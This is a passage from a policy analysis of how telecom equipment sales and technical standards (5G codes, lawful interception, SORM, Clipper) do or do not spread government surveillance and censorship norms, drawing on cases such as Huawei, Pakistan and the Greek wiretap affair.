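WAPI, China's system for encrypting Wi-Fi and checking who is connecting, is closer to a safety norm. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use it. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with selected Chinese companies that held the algorithm. Beijing postponed the requirement indefinitely in 2004 after American protests. In 2006 the members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rejected WAPI in favour of a competing design from the IEEE, the engineers' association behind Wi-Fi.

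Chinese regulators later required phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI as well. As Bradford's theory of the Brussels Effect would predict, manufacturers added it only to the phones they sold in China, because a second security system for one country was cheap to add.

### The vote over 5G's codes

Radio signals pick up errors on the way, so a transmitter adds extra bits that let the receiver find and repair the damage. In 2016, 3GPP had to choose a method of doing this for 5G. Qualcomm and many other companies supported LDPC, which handles long blocks of data quickly by running many small, overlapping checks in parallel. Huawei supported polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had published in 2009. Polar codes combine bits so that some positions become very reliable and others almost useless, then put the message in the reliable ones.

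The working group chose LDPC for users' data, which makes up most of the traffic, and polar codes for the short control messages that tell a phone when and how to transmit. Polar codes, which Huawei had backed, got the smaller role even though the company was already one of the world's largest sellers of network equipment.

The case is better known for a dispute over Lenovo's vote. Lenovo first supported Qualcomm's proposal and later voted for Huawei's. The working group settled the question in November 2016, and the public outcry came in May 2018, when Lenovo's co-founder wrote that Chinese companies should be united. The outcry therefore could not have changed Lenovo's vote, although Defense One (2021) describes the change as a response to an "epic backlash" in China. Lenovo may have come under private pressure earlier, and the outcry would have warned other Chinese companies about future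 votes.

The result also shows that a standard can spread without the hardware. The US government has effectively kept Huawei out of American mobile networks, yet a phone in Chicago uses polar codes whenever it connects to 5G. The decision gained Huawei patents but did nothing to spread China's rules, because an error-correcting code has no bearing on what the police may record or what an operator must protect.

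### New IP and facial recognition at the ITU

In 2019 Huawei made a more political attempt, proposing with Chinese operators and China's industry ministry that the ITU start designing a new set of internet protocols called "New IP". Huawei argued that the existing protocols would not cope with future uses such as holographic calls. Critics worried that the design would make it easier for governments to control traffic, and that the ITU would take over work that belonged to the IETF. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* reports that people saw the proposal as a challenge to the whole model of developing internet standards outside government.

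The IETF replied in 2020 that it saw no need for a new design, and the ITU did not adopt the plan. The ITU was the most likely place for equipment sales to turn into diplomatic support, because Huawei's customer countries in Africa and Asia count as much there as the United States. But the ITU works by consensus, so determined opposition from a group of Western governments was enough to block the plan. Support from customer countries can therefore help a supplier most with proposals that nobody else cares enough to block.

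Chinese companies, including ZTE and the camera maker Dahua, have drafted texts for ITU standards on facial recognition, and a person affiliated with Huawei has chaired the ITU study group on multimedia. The worry is that governments with few experts of their own will copy these texts into law or into contracts for police cameras. ITU standards have become regulatory policy in parts of Africa and Asia, according to *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*.

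That observation is about ITU standards in general, and the study names no country that has adopted the ones on facial recognition. Showing influence would take more specific evidence, such as a national law or a police contract that cites the ITU text. Even then, the standard may have added nothing, because a police force that buys Dahua's cameras gets Dahua's functions whether or not the ITU has described them. The claim that these standards have changed any buyer's rules is therefore unproven.

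### Sales, standards or research?

The GSM standard helped to create the sales. This is less likely with 5G because almost everyone now builds to the same specification, so a company whose design is rejected can still sell equipment that uses the chosen one. The company whose design is chosen gains mainly patent income. ITIF's 2021 paper gives maximum 5G royalties of $16.25 per phone for Qualcomm, $5.00 for Ericsson and $2.50 for Huawei, which is not the order of their equipment sales.

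Equipment sales could also help a company shape standards by funding its research. ITIF's 2020 report describes how this worked for Huawei. China's operators spend over 85% of their equipment budgets with Huawei and ZTE, and in one China Mobile award of 232,143 base stations, Huawei got 57% and Ericsson less than 12%. Huawei could spend the income from this protected market on research, then use the results in 3GPP and in competition abroad.

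ITIF estimated that if Ericsson and Nokia had made all of Huawei's and ZTE's sales, the industry would have produced 18% more accepted contributions to 5G. The estimate assumes that the two European companies would have kept contributing at the same rate per dollar of sales, which is doubtful after losing their main competitors.

Since then, Huawei's patent ranking has risen while its share of the equipment market has stayed flat, which fits research better than sales as the explanation. Its market share was 31% in ITIF's 2021 paper and 31% again in the first half of 2025. Over roughly the same years, its research spending rose from an average of 14% of revenue in 2017–2019 to 25.9% in the first half of 2026. A 2018 study that ITIF cites ranked Huawei eighth by the overall strength of its 5G patents, and LexisNexis now ranks it second by value. This evidence is only suggestive, because the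 two rankings use different methods and Huawei's research budget also covers AI and chips.

Research money is not enough to gain influence over standards without people who know how standards bodies work. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) found in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* that personal qualities matter most in who becomes a working-group chair. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* identifies earlier experience in standards bodies as the best predictor, and Huawei has recruited far more people with such experience than any other company. A government that wanted influence over standards would probably do better to pay for engineers and their travel than to subsidise exports. ITIF's 2021 paper recommends a similar policy, a tax credit for American companies' work on standards.

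Governments can also damage the system by trying to keep rivals out of it. After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, 3GPP's chairs briefly had to read out a statement at meetings about compliance with American export rules. Moeller and colleagues describe a future in which the West and China set up competing bodies. A supplier would then have more control over its own camp's standard, but that standard would no longer reach customers in the other camp.

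6G will be a further test of whether the biggest equipment sellers write the standards. The research company Ofinno says 3GPP began its 6G radio study in August 2025 and aims to finish it by May 2027. In June 2026, 3GPP approved the timetable for Release 21, the set of specifications that will define 6G, according to IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21*. The patent consultancy GreyB puts the share of participants from outside telecommunications at 43%, so the field is already wider than the equipment industry.

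Huawei is starting work on 6G standards while its sales are restricted in North America and parts of Europe. Outside China, Ericsson sold more radio equipment than Huawei in 2025, according to TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn*. If influence over standards comes mainly from foreign sales, Huawei should have less say over 6G than it had over 5G. If it comes mainly from research, the restrictions will matter only as far as they reduce the revenue that pays for the research.

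## Did buying Huawei networks change how governments control the internet?

Huawei's sales gave it less power over technical standards than its size would suggest, but its equipment may have changed how governments behave at home. Politicians and think tanks in Washington have argued for years that China exports "digital authoritarianism", meaning that a government that buys a Chinese network also learns to monitor and censor people as China does. The political scientists Carter and Carter (2025) describe *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* as the first credible attempt to measure this effect across many countries.

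The data come from AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, an American university, that tracks Chinese finance abroad. They cover 153 Huawei projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017. Communications projects make up about 90% of the value. Most transfers were small, with a median of $1.2 million, slightly more than the value of the surveillance equipment promised to Uganda's capital, Kampala, in 2014. Indonesia received the most, $391 million, including a $300 million credit to its state-owned telephone company.

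### Who bought from Huawei

A link between Huawei's equipment and repression would mean little if dictators were simply more likely to buy it, so Carter and Carter looked at which features of a country predict purchases. Populous countries, poorer countries and those already receiving Chinese aid bought more. Price probably explains much of this, since Huawei's equipment can cost up to 30% less than its competitors', partly because of Chinese subsidies.

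Autocracies received nearly 70% of the money if one excludes Indonesia, which counts as a democracy in the data. But after adjusting for population, income and the other features, Carter and Carter found no evidence that autocracies were more likely to buy. Costa Rica, one of Latin America's strongest democracies, was the fourth-largest recipient. By contrast, Chinese companies export facial recognition disproportionately to non-democracies with a history of unrest, according to research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues that Carter and Carter cite. Buying a Chinese phone network is therefore weak evidence that a government wants to repress its people, weaker than buying Chinese facial recognition.

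### What would have happened without Huawei?

A government that bought Huawei equipment might have tightened its control of the internet anyway, so comparing the years before and after the purchase would be misleading. Carter and Carter used generalized synthetic control, a method that estimates how each buyer would have developed without the equipment.

The method first identifies trends shared by countries that never received a Huawei transfer. It then uses at least five years of data from before each buyer's purchase to measure how closely the buyer followed those trends, and projects what would have happened without the purchase. The estimated effect is the difference between this projection and the actual outcome. In an invented example, a country's filtering score is projected to rise from 1.0 to 1.5 but rises to 1.9, so the estimated effect is 0.4.

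Carter and Carter adjusted for wealth, protests, coups, elections and electricity supply, and analysed autocracies and democracies separately. Their measures of repression come from V-Dem, which asks experts to rate each country's political practices. The table gives the estimated effect of a transfer of at least $1 million. An asterisk marks results that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The middle column comes from a second method, staggered differences-in-differences, which compares changes in buyers with changes in other countries. Carter and Carter consider this method less suitable for these data.

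| Form of repression | Autocracies, main method | Autocracies, second method | Democracies, main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering websites | +0.40* | +0.26* | +0.08 |
| Shutting down the internet | +0.43* | +0.28* | −0.13 |
| Monitoring social media | +0.40* | +0.04 | +0.20 |
| Arrests for online content | +0.21* | +0.13* | −0.18 |

Carter and Carter put the increases in filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20% to 25% of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy, and the increase in arrests at about 10%. The filtering figure looks slightly high, because the average autocracy scores 0.94 on filtering and the average democracy −1.28, so an effect of 0.40 is about 18% of the 2.22 gap. The effects generally take a year or two to appear. After ten years, the increase in shutdowns reaches about 35% of the gap.

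### How well the results hold up

The evidence that buying Huawei networks affects internet control is strongest for filtering and shutdowns. Under the second method, both effects shrink by about a third but remain clear, while the effect on monitoring disappears. Carter and Carter (2024), in their *Online Appendix*, call the results of this check "substantively unchanged", which overstates the evidence on monitoring. In a simpler regression, only shutdowns had a clear link to buying Huawei networks.

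The experts who rate countries might also assume that governments close to China are repressive. Carter and Carter tested this by checking whether other Chinese money appeared to increase repression too, and reported no evidence that it did. But among autocracies, large amounts of Chinese official finance were associated with increases of 0.31 in monitoring and 0.19 in arrests, close to the estimates for Huawei. The Huawei results for monitoring and arrests may therefore reflect close relations with China in general, or the experts' assumptions about countries close to China. None of the other kinds of Chinese support had a clear effect on filtering.

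Carter and Carter also found that wider internet access, broadband and telephone use had no effect on repression, and concluded that Huawei's transfers were distinctive. But they didn't compare Huawei with Ericsson, Nokia or any other seller of the same equipment. An autocracy that bought a similar system from a European company might have used it in the same way.

Carter and Carter found no "clear or consistent" effect in democracies, which is a weaker claim than finding no effect. Their estimate for monitoring in democracies is half the one for autocracies, and too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or the autocratic figure. When they lowered the threshold for democracy to include some less democratic regimes, the estimate for democracies rose to 0.39, about the same as for autocracies.

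The strength of a country's institutions seems to matter more than whether it is classed as a democracy. Carter and Carter estimate that a democracy scoring 0.5 on V-Dem's rule-of-law scale, which runs from 0 to 1, would increase its monitoring by about 0.54 after a Huawei transfer, and that the effect would fall to zero at a score of about 0.8. In Zambia, an elected government used Huawei technology to intercept journalists' encrypted messages and track them down for arrest. In Costa Rica, by contrast, prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020 over a unit that had quietly collected citizens' confidential data, and the president disbanded the unit.

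Synthetic control can't fully solve the selection problem, because it assumes that a buyer would have kept to its earlier pattern without the purchase. Suppose a president who has never censored much starts to fear losing the next election, buys filtering equipment and uses it. The method would attribute all the new censorship to the purchase, although the president's fear caused both.

Huawei's contracts are often secret, so some countries that the researchers treated as non-buyers probably did buy. Carter and Carter argue that this makes their estimates too low, since it hides part of the difference between buyers and non-buyers. That is right if the contracts are missing at random. But if researchers find contracts more easily in countries that have already attracted attention for abuses, the estimates could be too high.

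The data also leave out other Chinese companies and everything after 2017. ZTE, for example, helped Venezuela build a database behind a national identity card that records voting, social media use and medical histories. *Massive leak exposes how China's Great Firewall is being exported* (Rogin and Corkery, 2025) reports that, according to leaked documents, a little-known Chinese company has been exporting tools like those of China's national censorship system, the "Great Firewall", to Myanmar, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. TechRadar's *Great Firewall in a Box* describes a system that can block a news article or drop a video call. Unlike buying a phone network, buying such a product plainly shows that a government has decided to censor.

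### Huawei's filtering devices

A middlebox is a device inside a network that inspects or blocks traffic. Carter and Carter say that researchers have found Huawei's middleboxes in 72 countries, and that at least 18 of those countries have used them for censorship. This would explain how buying a network could lead to more filtering.

The original study, *China's Surveillance State* (Weber and Ververis, 2021), gives slightly different numbers. It combined data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, with data from OONI, a project whose volunteers test which websites their networks block. The researchers counted 1,799 devices in 69 countries and found evidence of censorship in 17. The figures of 72 and 18 come from an article by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), which interviewed the researchers a few months later. The difference hardly matters. The parent company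 of Top10VPN, a website that reviews tools for getting around censorship, paid for and published the study.

By either count, about three-quarters of the countries with these middleboxes showed no sign of using them to censor. Network operators also use middleboxes to manage congestion and block malicious traffic, so finding one doesn't show what it is used for. Some of the censorship was clearly political. For example, networks in Burundi used Huawei technology to block Iwacu, an independent news site. Weber and Ververis also studied blocking in Turkey and in Cuba, where the state runs the only internet provider.

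### The "Beijing Effect" in Pakistan

In *The Beijing Effect*, the legal scholars Erie and Streinz looked for China's influence on written rules as well as conduct. They studied data governance, the rules and practices that determine who can collect, store, move and see data. They rejected the idea of digital authoritarianism because it assumes that China has a single model, that it can impose this model on others, and that all non-democracies would use it the same way.

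Erie and Streinz's "Beijing Effect" combines what China supplies with what buyers want, and they think demand is the stronger force. Governments are attracted to "data sovereignty", the idea that a state should control the data within its borders, and China promotes this idea in international bodies. Chinese companies help write technical standards, and they build the cables, data centers and platforms that poorer countries need.

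In Bradford's Brussels Effect, companies follow strict European rules everywhere. Foreign companies, however, usually follow Chinese data law only in China, because storing and processing data differently in one country is fairly cheap.

Huawei's equipment changed what officials in Pakistan did without any change in the law. Erie and Streinz tested their account with interviews there between 2017 and 2020. Pakistan is a close partner of China, and the two countries' joint plan for 2017 to 2030 includes fibre-optic cables, a national data center, city camera systems and the adoption of China's digital television standard. In 2016 Huawei won an $84.7 million contract for a police system in Lahore with about 10,000 cameras. The system's cabinets contained undisclosed Wi-Fi transmitters. Members of civil society told the researchers that the police authority used the technology to remove online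 material, which it had no legal power to do. The army and intelligence services also began using networks that Huawei had built for police and traffic control.

Pakistan's written rules took much less from China. A 1996 law, passed 13 years before China Mobile entered the Pakistani market, let the government monitor communications and limited the use of encryption. A 2016 law on electronic crimes requires internet providers to keep users' data for a year and lets the regulator block content to protect the "glory of Islam" or national security. The religious ground did not come from China. In 2019, Pakistan gave its corporate regulator wide powers to seize electronic devices after pressure from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering.

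The clearest sign of Chinese influence on the law is a 2012 case in Lahore, where the court suggested that Pakistan legislate against blasphemous websites, as other Islamic countries and China had done. Erie and Streinz describe the overall relationship as "congruence", aided by Pakistan's reliance on Chinese infrastructure. The two governments wanted similar powers for partly different reasons.

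The same year, Pakistan asked companies to bid for a national system to block websites. Activists shamed five leading technology companies into promising not to supply it. Two Chinese companies and one Canadian company stayed silent. The Canadian company eventually provided a modified version, so a government that wanted to censor did not need a Chinese supplier. The public campaign also made the "China model" unpopular in Pakistan.

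Buying Chinese equipment didn't make Pakistan defer to Chinese companies either. In October 2020 the regulator banned TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and lifted the ban 11 days later. Lawyers who knew the case attributed it to struggles within Pakistan, not Chinese pressure.

Erie and Streinz studied only Pakistan, which they chose partly because of its unusually close ties with China. Because many of the agreements are secret, they relied on interviews for much of their information. Their evidence can show that China did not simply export its approach to Pakistan, but not how much stricter or looser Pakistan's rules would be if it had bought its cables elsewhere.

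### African buyers and their own aims

Some researchers put even more weight on the buyers. They argue that governments choose surveillance tools for purposes they already have, and that China matters because it offers affordable products and loans. Huawei had built half of Africa's 3G networks and about 70% of its 4G networks by 2021, according to *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. With so much equipment from one supplier, differences in how African governments behave must have other causes.

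Uganda passed its surveillance and online speech laws before it got most of its Chinese surveillance equipment. In 2010, Parliament gave the government power to monitor private communications, and in 2011 it added the power to punish online speech. President Museveni received a small Huawei camera system for Kampala in 2015, and in 2019 the security forces signed a $126 million contract for Huawei's facial recognition. The government had also ignored its own laws when it spied on opponents, so the equipment probably made surveillance easier without changing anyone's view of whether it was acceptable.

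Ghana also bought from Huawei and became known for its technology industry. Carter and Carter credit Huawei's transfers with helping to raise the share of Ghanaians online to 53% by 2022.

Kenya shows that a country can get its equipment and its law from different places. After the 2013 attack on the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi, the government hired the phone company Safaricom to build a police communications and camera network, and Huawei supplied equipment for it. When Kenya passed a data protection law in 2019, it borrowed heavily from the EU's.

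The demand-side account explains less well the cases in which Chinese companies did more than deliver equipment. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei engineers helped Ugandan police break into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a musician and opposition politician, and gave similar help in Zambia. Huawei denied this. The political scientist Steven Feldstein has found that several governments bought tools of digital repression and then struggled to use them, so help from engineers on site could determine whether a government managed to spy on an opponent.

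Venezuela is the best evidence that China can supply the aim of surveillance as well as the equipment. Officials went looking for an identity card system and returned with a plan to monitor citizens. An adviser who worked on the project told Reuters, "What we saw in China changed everything." Even so, the government had to want that plan. The adviser, who objected to it, says he was assaulted and accused of treason.

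Carter and Carter, Erie and Streinz, and the researchers who focus on demand all think that the buyer's institutions largely determine how it uses the equipment, but they disagree about how much the supplier adds. Cheap loans and trained engineers can increase repression even if every buyer's aims stay the same, because a government that wanted to filter the internet but couldn't afford it now can. Erie and Streinz also expect governments to become more dependent as Chinese companies run more of the infrastructure that those governments would need to control their own data.

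### From networks to AI governance

China calls the digital part of its Belt and Road infrastructure program the Digital Silk Road. Chinese officials introduced it in 2015, but companies lead most of the work, and some have applied the label to projects they had already planned. Until 2019 the program mainly promoted cables, phone networks and camera systems for cities. Thibaut says official references to the program then fell sharply as the United States campaigned against Chinese equipment.

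Since 2023, Beijing has revived the program with an emphasis on what Xi Jinping calls "soft connectivity", which includes services, training, standards and rules for AI. That year China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which stresses state sovereignty and a larger role for developing countries. In 2025 it announced an AI training program for the Global South and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Chinese companies also sell cloud computing, AI models and policy templates on top of networks they built earlier.

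Most of the support Thibaut finds for China's approach is diplomatic. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries develop AI skills and infrastructure. China and Zambia set up a UN group on the same subject, which Burundi, Pakistan, Uganda and Venezuela have joined. In 2025 the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and South Africa, called for global AI rules under the UN.

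This is weak evidence that selling networks changes rules. Countries that keep Huawei out of their networks also supported the unanimous resolution, and an offer of training is easy to accept. Thibaut attributes much of the alignment to practical interests, such as the need for infrastructure, and cites a study finding that countries receiving more Chinese commercial finance vote more often with China at the UN. But a government can vote with its lender without changing its domestic laws. Stronger evidence would be an AI law that copies a Chinese template, or a ministry that evaluates AI systems by Chinese criteria because its cloud provider supplied them.

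Buyers also set terms for Chinese sellers. In Saudi Arabia, Alibaba licensed its cloud technology to a joint venture. The Saudi Telecom Company owns 55% of the venture and runs its operations. The Saudi government got the technology and kept more control over it than an ordinary customer would have.

### Does the hardware create a norm or equip one?

Carter and Carter's results meet the first test of influence, a change in conduct, at least for internet filtering and shutdowns in autocracies. There is much less evidence that buying the networks changed written rules. Uganda and Pakistan had laws allowing surveillance before the Chinese systems arrived, and Kenya followed Europe's example in its data law.

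It is harder to show that the change would not have happened without Huawei. Synthetic control compares a buyer with an estimate of the same country without the transfer, but a government that Huawei turned away might have bought from another supplier. The answer probably depends on the buyer's budget and skills. A rich autocracy could have replaced Huawei fairly easily, while a poor one might have waited years for a loan and for engineers to make the system work.

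The last test is whether a government's conduct continues when it can choose other suppliers. Effects that last ten years don't settle this, because the equipment is often still in place. Pakistan is a more useful case. It sought a national filter in 2012, got one from a Canadian company, and later appeared in the leaked documents as a customer of a Chinese company other than Huawei. The government still wanted to filter the internet after changing suppliers, which suggests that the norm was its own.

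Filtering spreads easily because it gives a government power over other people. In the bargaining example, C would be negative for a government that already wants to censor, so that government would pay extra for filtering. An AI safety requirement is usually less appealing to a government because it restricts the government itself or the companies it wants to support. Most of the buyers in Carter and Carter's data that increased their control of the internet wanted that control, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would accept a rule they did not want.

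## What happens when a legal requirement is built into exported equipment?

A phone company can receive a surveillance function it never ordered, because police elsewhere asked for it and the manufacturer put it in the machines it sells everywhere. Lawful interception, a set of functions that let authorities legally tap communications, reached many of the world's phone networks this way. Governments that censor the internet, by contrast, usually choose to buy the tools for it.

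### From American law to a global specification

Police could once tap a phone by attaching wires to its line. Digital switches, the computers that connect calls, made this harder, and in 1994 the US Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a phone company must be able to isolate one customer's communications and pass them to the government as they happen, once a court order or other legal authority allows it. The same law, which also includes the U.S. Code's *Notices of capacity requirements*, requires manufacturers to offer phone companies the necessary features at a reasonable charge.

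Congress left the design to industry. A company that follows a published industry standard counts as complying, and the federal rule reproduced on FindLaw gives J-STD-025 as an example.

European governments followed within three months. The Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 17 January 1995 on the lawful interception of telecommunications* (1995) lists what police need from a network. They want real-time access to everything sent to and from a target, along with the most accurate location the network has for a mobile phone. They also want the interception hidden from the target and, if the operator encrypts traffic, an unencrypted copy.

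Statewatch, a civil liberties group that republished the resolution, says that the EU took this list from the FBI with a few small changes, and that governments adopted it without consulting any parliament. Statewatch criticizes the policy, but *ENFOPOL 98*, a later official paper from the Council of the European Union, also says that law enforcement agencies wrote the list to guide the telecommunications industry. If Statewatch is right, American requirements entered European policy through cooperation between police forces, not through equipment sales.

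The resolution bound nobody outside the EU, so the list needed another route to manufacturers. In September 1995 the Dutch government proposed sending the list to international standards bodies (Council of the European Union, *Draft letter to international telecommunications standardization bodies*, 1995). The European standards organisation ETSI set up a committee on interception, and ETSI's *TC LI* still lists support for the 1995 resolution as part of the committee's work. 3GPP's *3G Security; Lawful Interception Requirements* (1999) cites both the EU resolution and the American J-STD-025.

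In 3GPP's design, a police agency sends a request to the network operator. Authorised staff enter the target's phone number, or the identity number of the SIM card or handset. Whenever the target makes a call, sends a text, uses data or changes location, the network copies the content and details of the communication, such as who called whom, and sends both to the police. The target's phone must work exactly as before.

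Countries differ on who may order a tap and in what format police receive it. 3GPP therefore included the requirements common to all regional rules and left the rest to national authorities. These authorities decide, for example, whether police receive decrypted calls or a key to decrypt them. A manufacturer can write and test most of the software once and adapt only the final connection. Leaving interception out for some customers would mean maintaining another version of the software that controls every call. ETSI says that countries around the world are adopting its standards because they increase efficiency and reduce costs. This is plausible, but ETSI is describing its own work.

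The requirements have lasted, and 3GPP (2024) introduces the current version with almost the same sentence it used in 1999. Nokia (2022) describes lawful interception as a standard capability of every network in almost every country, and says that both international standards and local rules require it to make its products compatible.

### The Greek taps

The best-documented misuse of these functions happened at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, on switches supplied by Ericsson. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed it in *The Athens Affair* from the records of a Greek parliamentary inquiry.

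Ericsson's system for lawful taps used two programs. One ran in the switch and copied the target's calls to a police line. The other was a management program where staff entered each court order. An auditor could compare the list of orders with the switch's list of taps, and a tap without an order would be a sign of abuse.

Vodafone had not bought the interception option, but when it upgraded its switches in early 2003, the new version included the software that copied calls. It did not include the management program, which could reveal an illegal tap and cost extra. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that operators had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords that activated the interception function.

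In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in the switch software so they could start taps directly. They kept the list of tapped numbers in a hidden area of memory. They also appear to have changed the command that listed active programs to leave out their own. If they typed six spaces after an ordinary command, the switch stopped recording what they did.

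The altered switches sent copies of calls to a set of prepaid mobile phones. The roughly 100 targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the US embassy. The taps continued until March 2005. Vodafone found out only because the intruders had updated their software in January and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. It asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of unauthorised code.

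Vodafone had not asked for the function, and the two companies disagree about whether it knew the function was there. Ericsson's chief executive in Greece told parliament that Vodafone had been informed, which Vodafone denied, according to Fierce Wireless' *Vodafone, Ericsson clash over Greek wiretap issue*. Prevelakis and Spinellis cite a letter from Ericsson that came with the upgrade and mentioned the software, so Ericsson seems to be right, though that doesn't mean anyone at Vodafone understood the risk. Vodafone ordered the full interception package in October 2005, after the scandal.

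Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) blames the US National Security Agency (NSA). Its evidence includes leaked NSA documents about hacking Greek phone companies before the Olympics, and a SIM card from one of the prepaid phones that was also used in a phone registered to the US embassy. An unnamed former intelligence official told The Intercept that the Greek government had approved taps for the Olympics and that the NSA secretly switched them back on afterwards. That claim is much weaker than the evidence linking the phones to the embassy. If it is true, a function that police had requested for use in their own countries let a foreign intelligence agency spy on an allied government.

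As far as these accounts show, the upgrade did not change Greek law. The Intercept reports that Greece had no law allowing such wiretaps at the time of the Olympics, but the Global Network Initiative (2017) describes a 1994 law that set out how authorities could request them. The software that let Vodafone's switches tap calls arrived more than two years before Greece had detailed rules for how an operator should do it. Those rules came in a decree on technical procedures that took effect on 10 March 2005.

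### A tap that works for anyone

A network must hide a lawful wiretap from the person it targets, so anyone who gains control of the interception function can also tap phones in secret. Only independent records can expose them, and these were poor in Greece, where Vodafone's switches kept activity logs for just five days because billing data took up the space.

In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis reports that two American security researchers, Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, saw the case as evidence that interception functions become attractive targets for abuse. Bellovin also stressed the importance of keeping logs and having sound procedures.

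The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* explains that American law requires phone companies to ensure that only their own employees can activate a tap, not the agency that wants it. This rule doesn't apply to a switch exported to another country. For the same protection, the buyer's government would have to pass a similar rule and check that companies followed it.

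### The IETF's refusal

Bellovin had helped make the case against built-in wiretapping four years before the Greek taps. In 1999, some IETF engineers working on internet telephony asked whether the design should include interception. The organisation had never added such a feature, so its leaders opened a public debate. Close to 500 people joined a mailing list, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Some thought governments had no right to wiretap. Others argued that someone would build the function anyway, so the engineers who knew the technology best should do it. In a show of hands, few supported adding it and many opposed it, but a large group abstained.

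In RFC 2804, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2000) announced that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. It gave practical reasons and took no position on whether wiretapping was moral. It argued that an international body was the wrong place to implement national laws, because those laws differ. It also argued that a wiretapping function makes a system more complex, and that complexity creates security flaws even if nobody uses the function. The IETF predicted that people would use effective wiretapping tools illegally as well as legally.

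The IETF could refuse because, unlike the ITU, it gives governments no votes. The refusal also broke no law, since CALEA puts its duties on phone companies and manufacturers, which must meet them even if no standard exists. In the message that opened the debate, the IETF leadership had asked whether it could leave the work to another organisation. ETSI and 3GPP were already doing it for phone networks.

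The IETF's decision not to consider wiretapping requirements in its standards didn't keep interception out of internet equipment. Cisco published its own interception design, and the IETF's leaders added a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for why such designs are left to individual companies. A government could still require Cisco's customers to use the design.

RFC 2804 probably mattered more for its support of strong encryption. If two people encrypt a conversation on their own devices, the network can copy only scrambled data, and the IETF saw no technical way to let police read it. 3GPP's specification also did not require networks to remove encryption that users had added themselves.

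### SORM and its spread

Russia's System for Operative Investigative Activities (SORM) requires phone and internet companies to install monitoring equipment that connects to a control panel at a security agency. Officers choose targets at the panel, and the company is not allowed to know whom they are tapping. *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025), by the commercial security firm Recorded Future, notes that the European Court of Human Rights was concerned in 2015 that no logs of SORM searches were available, which made misuse almost impossible to investigate.

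According to Bourgelais's *Commonwealth of Surveillance States*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now, the Soviet KGB began SORM in the mid-1980s as a research project on tapping landlines. Later versions added internet traffic and long-term storage of subscriber data.

Several neighbouring states have written SORM into their own rules. Belarus introduced it by presidential edict in March 2010, and the state phone company reported installing it in 2012. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan require compatible equipment for an operating licence. Kazakhstan issued SORM regulations in 2017. When the Swedish operator Tele2 left Kazakhstan, it reported that it could not tell how often the authorities used SORM or whether they had warrants.

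Russian companies have supplied equipment to all four countries, helped by lower prices. In 2012, a Kyrgyz parliamentary committee found that Russian equipment would cost about a third as much as equipment from the US-Israeli company Verint. Bourgelais reports that a program associated with Russia's Interior Ministry brought the internet version to Central Asia, where local security services struggled to find staff who could operate it.

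But shared institutions seem to matter more than the equipment. When the Soviet Union broke up, many regional branches of the KGB became the security services of the new states. They modelled their laws on Moscow's and used similar technology, according to Privacy International's *In ex-Soviet states, Russian spy tech still watches you*. OpenNet Initiative's *CIS Overview* says many of the region's leaders had held power in Soviet times and officials continued to coordinate. Kerr's *Internet Policy Diffusion and Coordination in the Former Soviet Region* attributes the similarities in how these governments control the internet to both copying and coordination.

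Even in Russia, SORM doesn't depend on Russian switches. Nokia sold equipment there until 2022 and says another company converted Nokia's standard interception interface to meet Russian requirements. Russian law determined how the authorities used equipment that a Finnish company had built to international standards.

Russian suppliers also have customers in countries without SORM. CEPA's *Russia Exports Digital Surveillance Despite Sanctions* reports that Protei, one of the main makers of SORM equipment, operates in 35 countries, including Italy. Italy has not adopted SORM. The comparison is rough because Protei also sells other products.

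Cuba and Nicaragua bought from Russian suppliers but were never part of the Soviet Union, so they are a better test than former Soviet states of whether equipment can spread Russia's interception rules. Recorded Future found that their laws are compatible with SORM but don't mention it. In Nicaragua, as in Uganda and Pakistan, the government's power to intercept came before the equipment. A 2010 law required networks to allow interception, and one internet provider has used a SORM-compatible Russian product since 2014.

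### The Clipper chip

An interception function in the network is of little use if callers encrypt their conversations. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but let the US government decrypt them. Clipper is the closest precedent for current proposals to put functions in AI chips that verify or limit how the chips are used.

The NSA designed the chip around a secret cipher. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two halves that were useless separately. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would hold one half and an office of the Treasury Department the other.

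At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key. Each chip encrypted the temporary key with its own permanent key, added its serial number, encrypted the result again with a key that all Clipper chips shared, and sent it along with the call. Police who had tapped the line could use the shared key to read the serial number. With legal authorisation, they could then get both halves of that chip's permanent key, recover the temporary key and listen.

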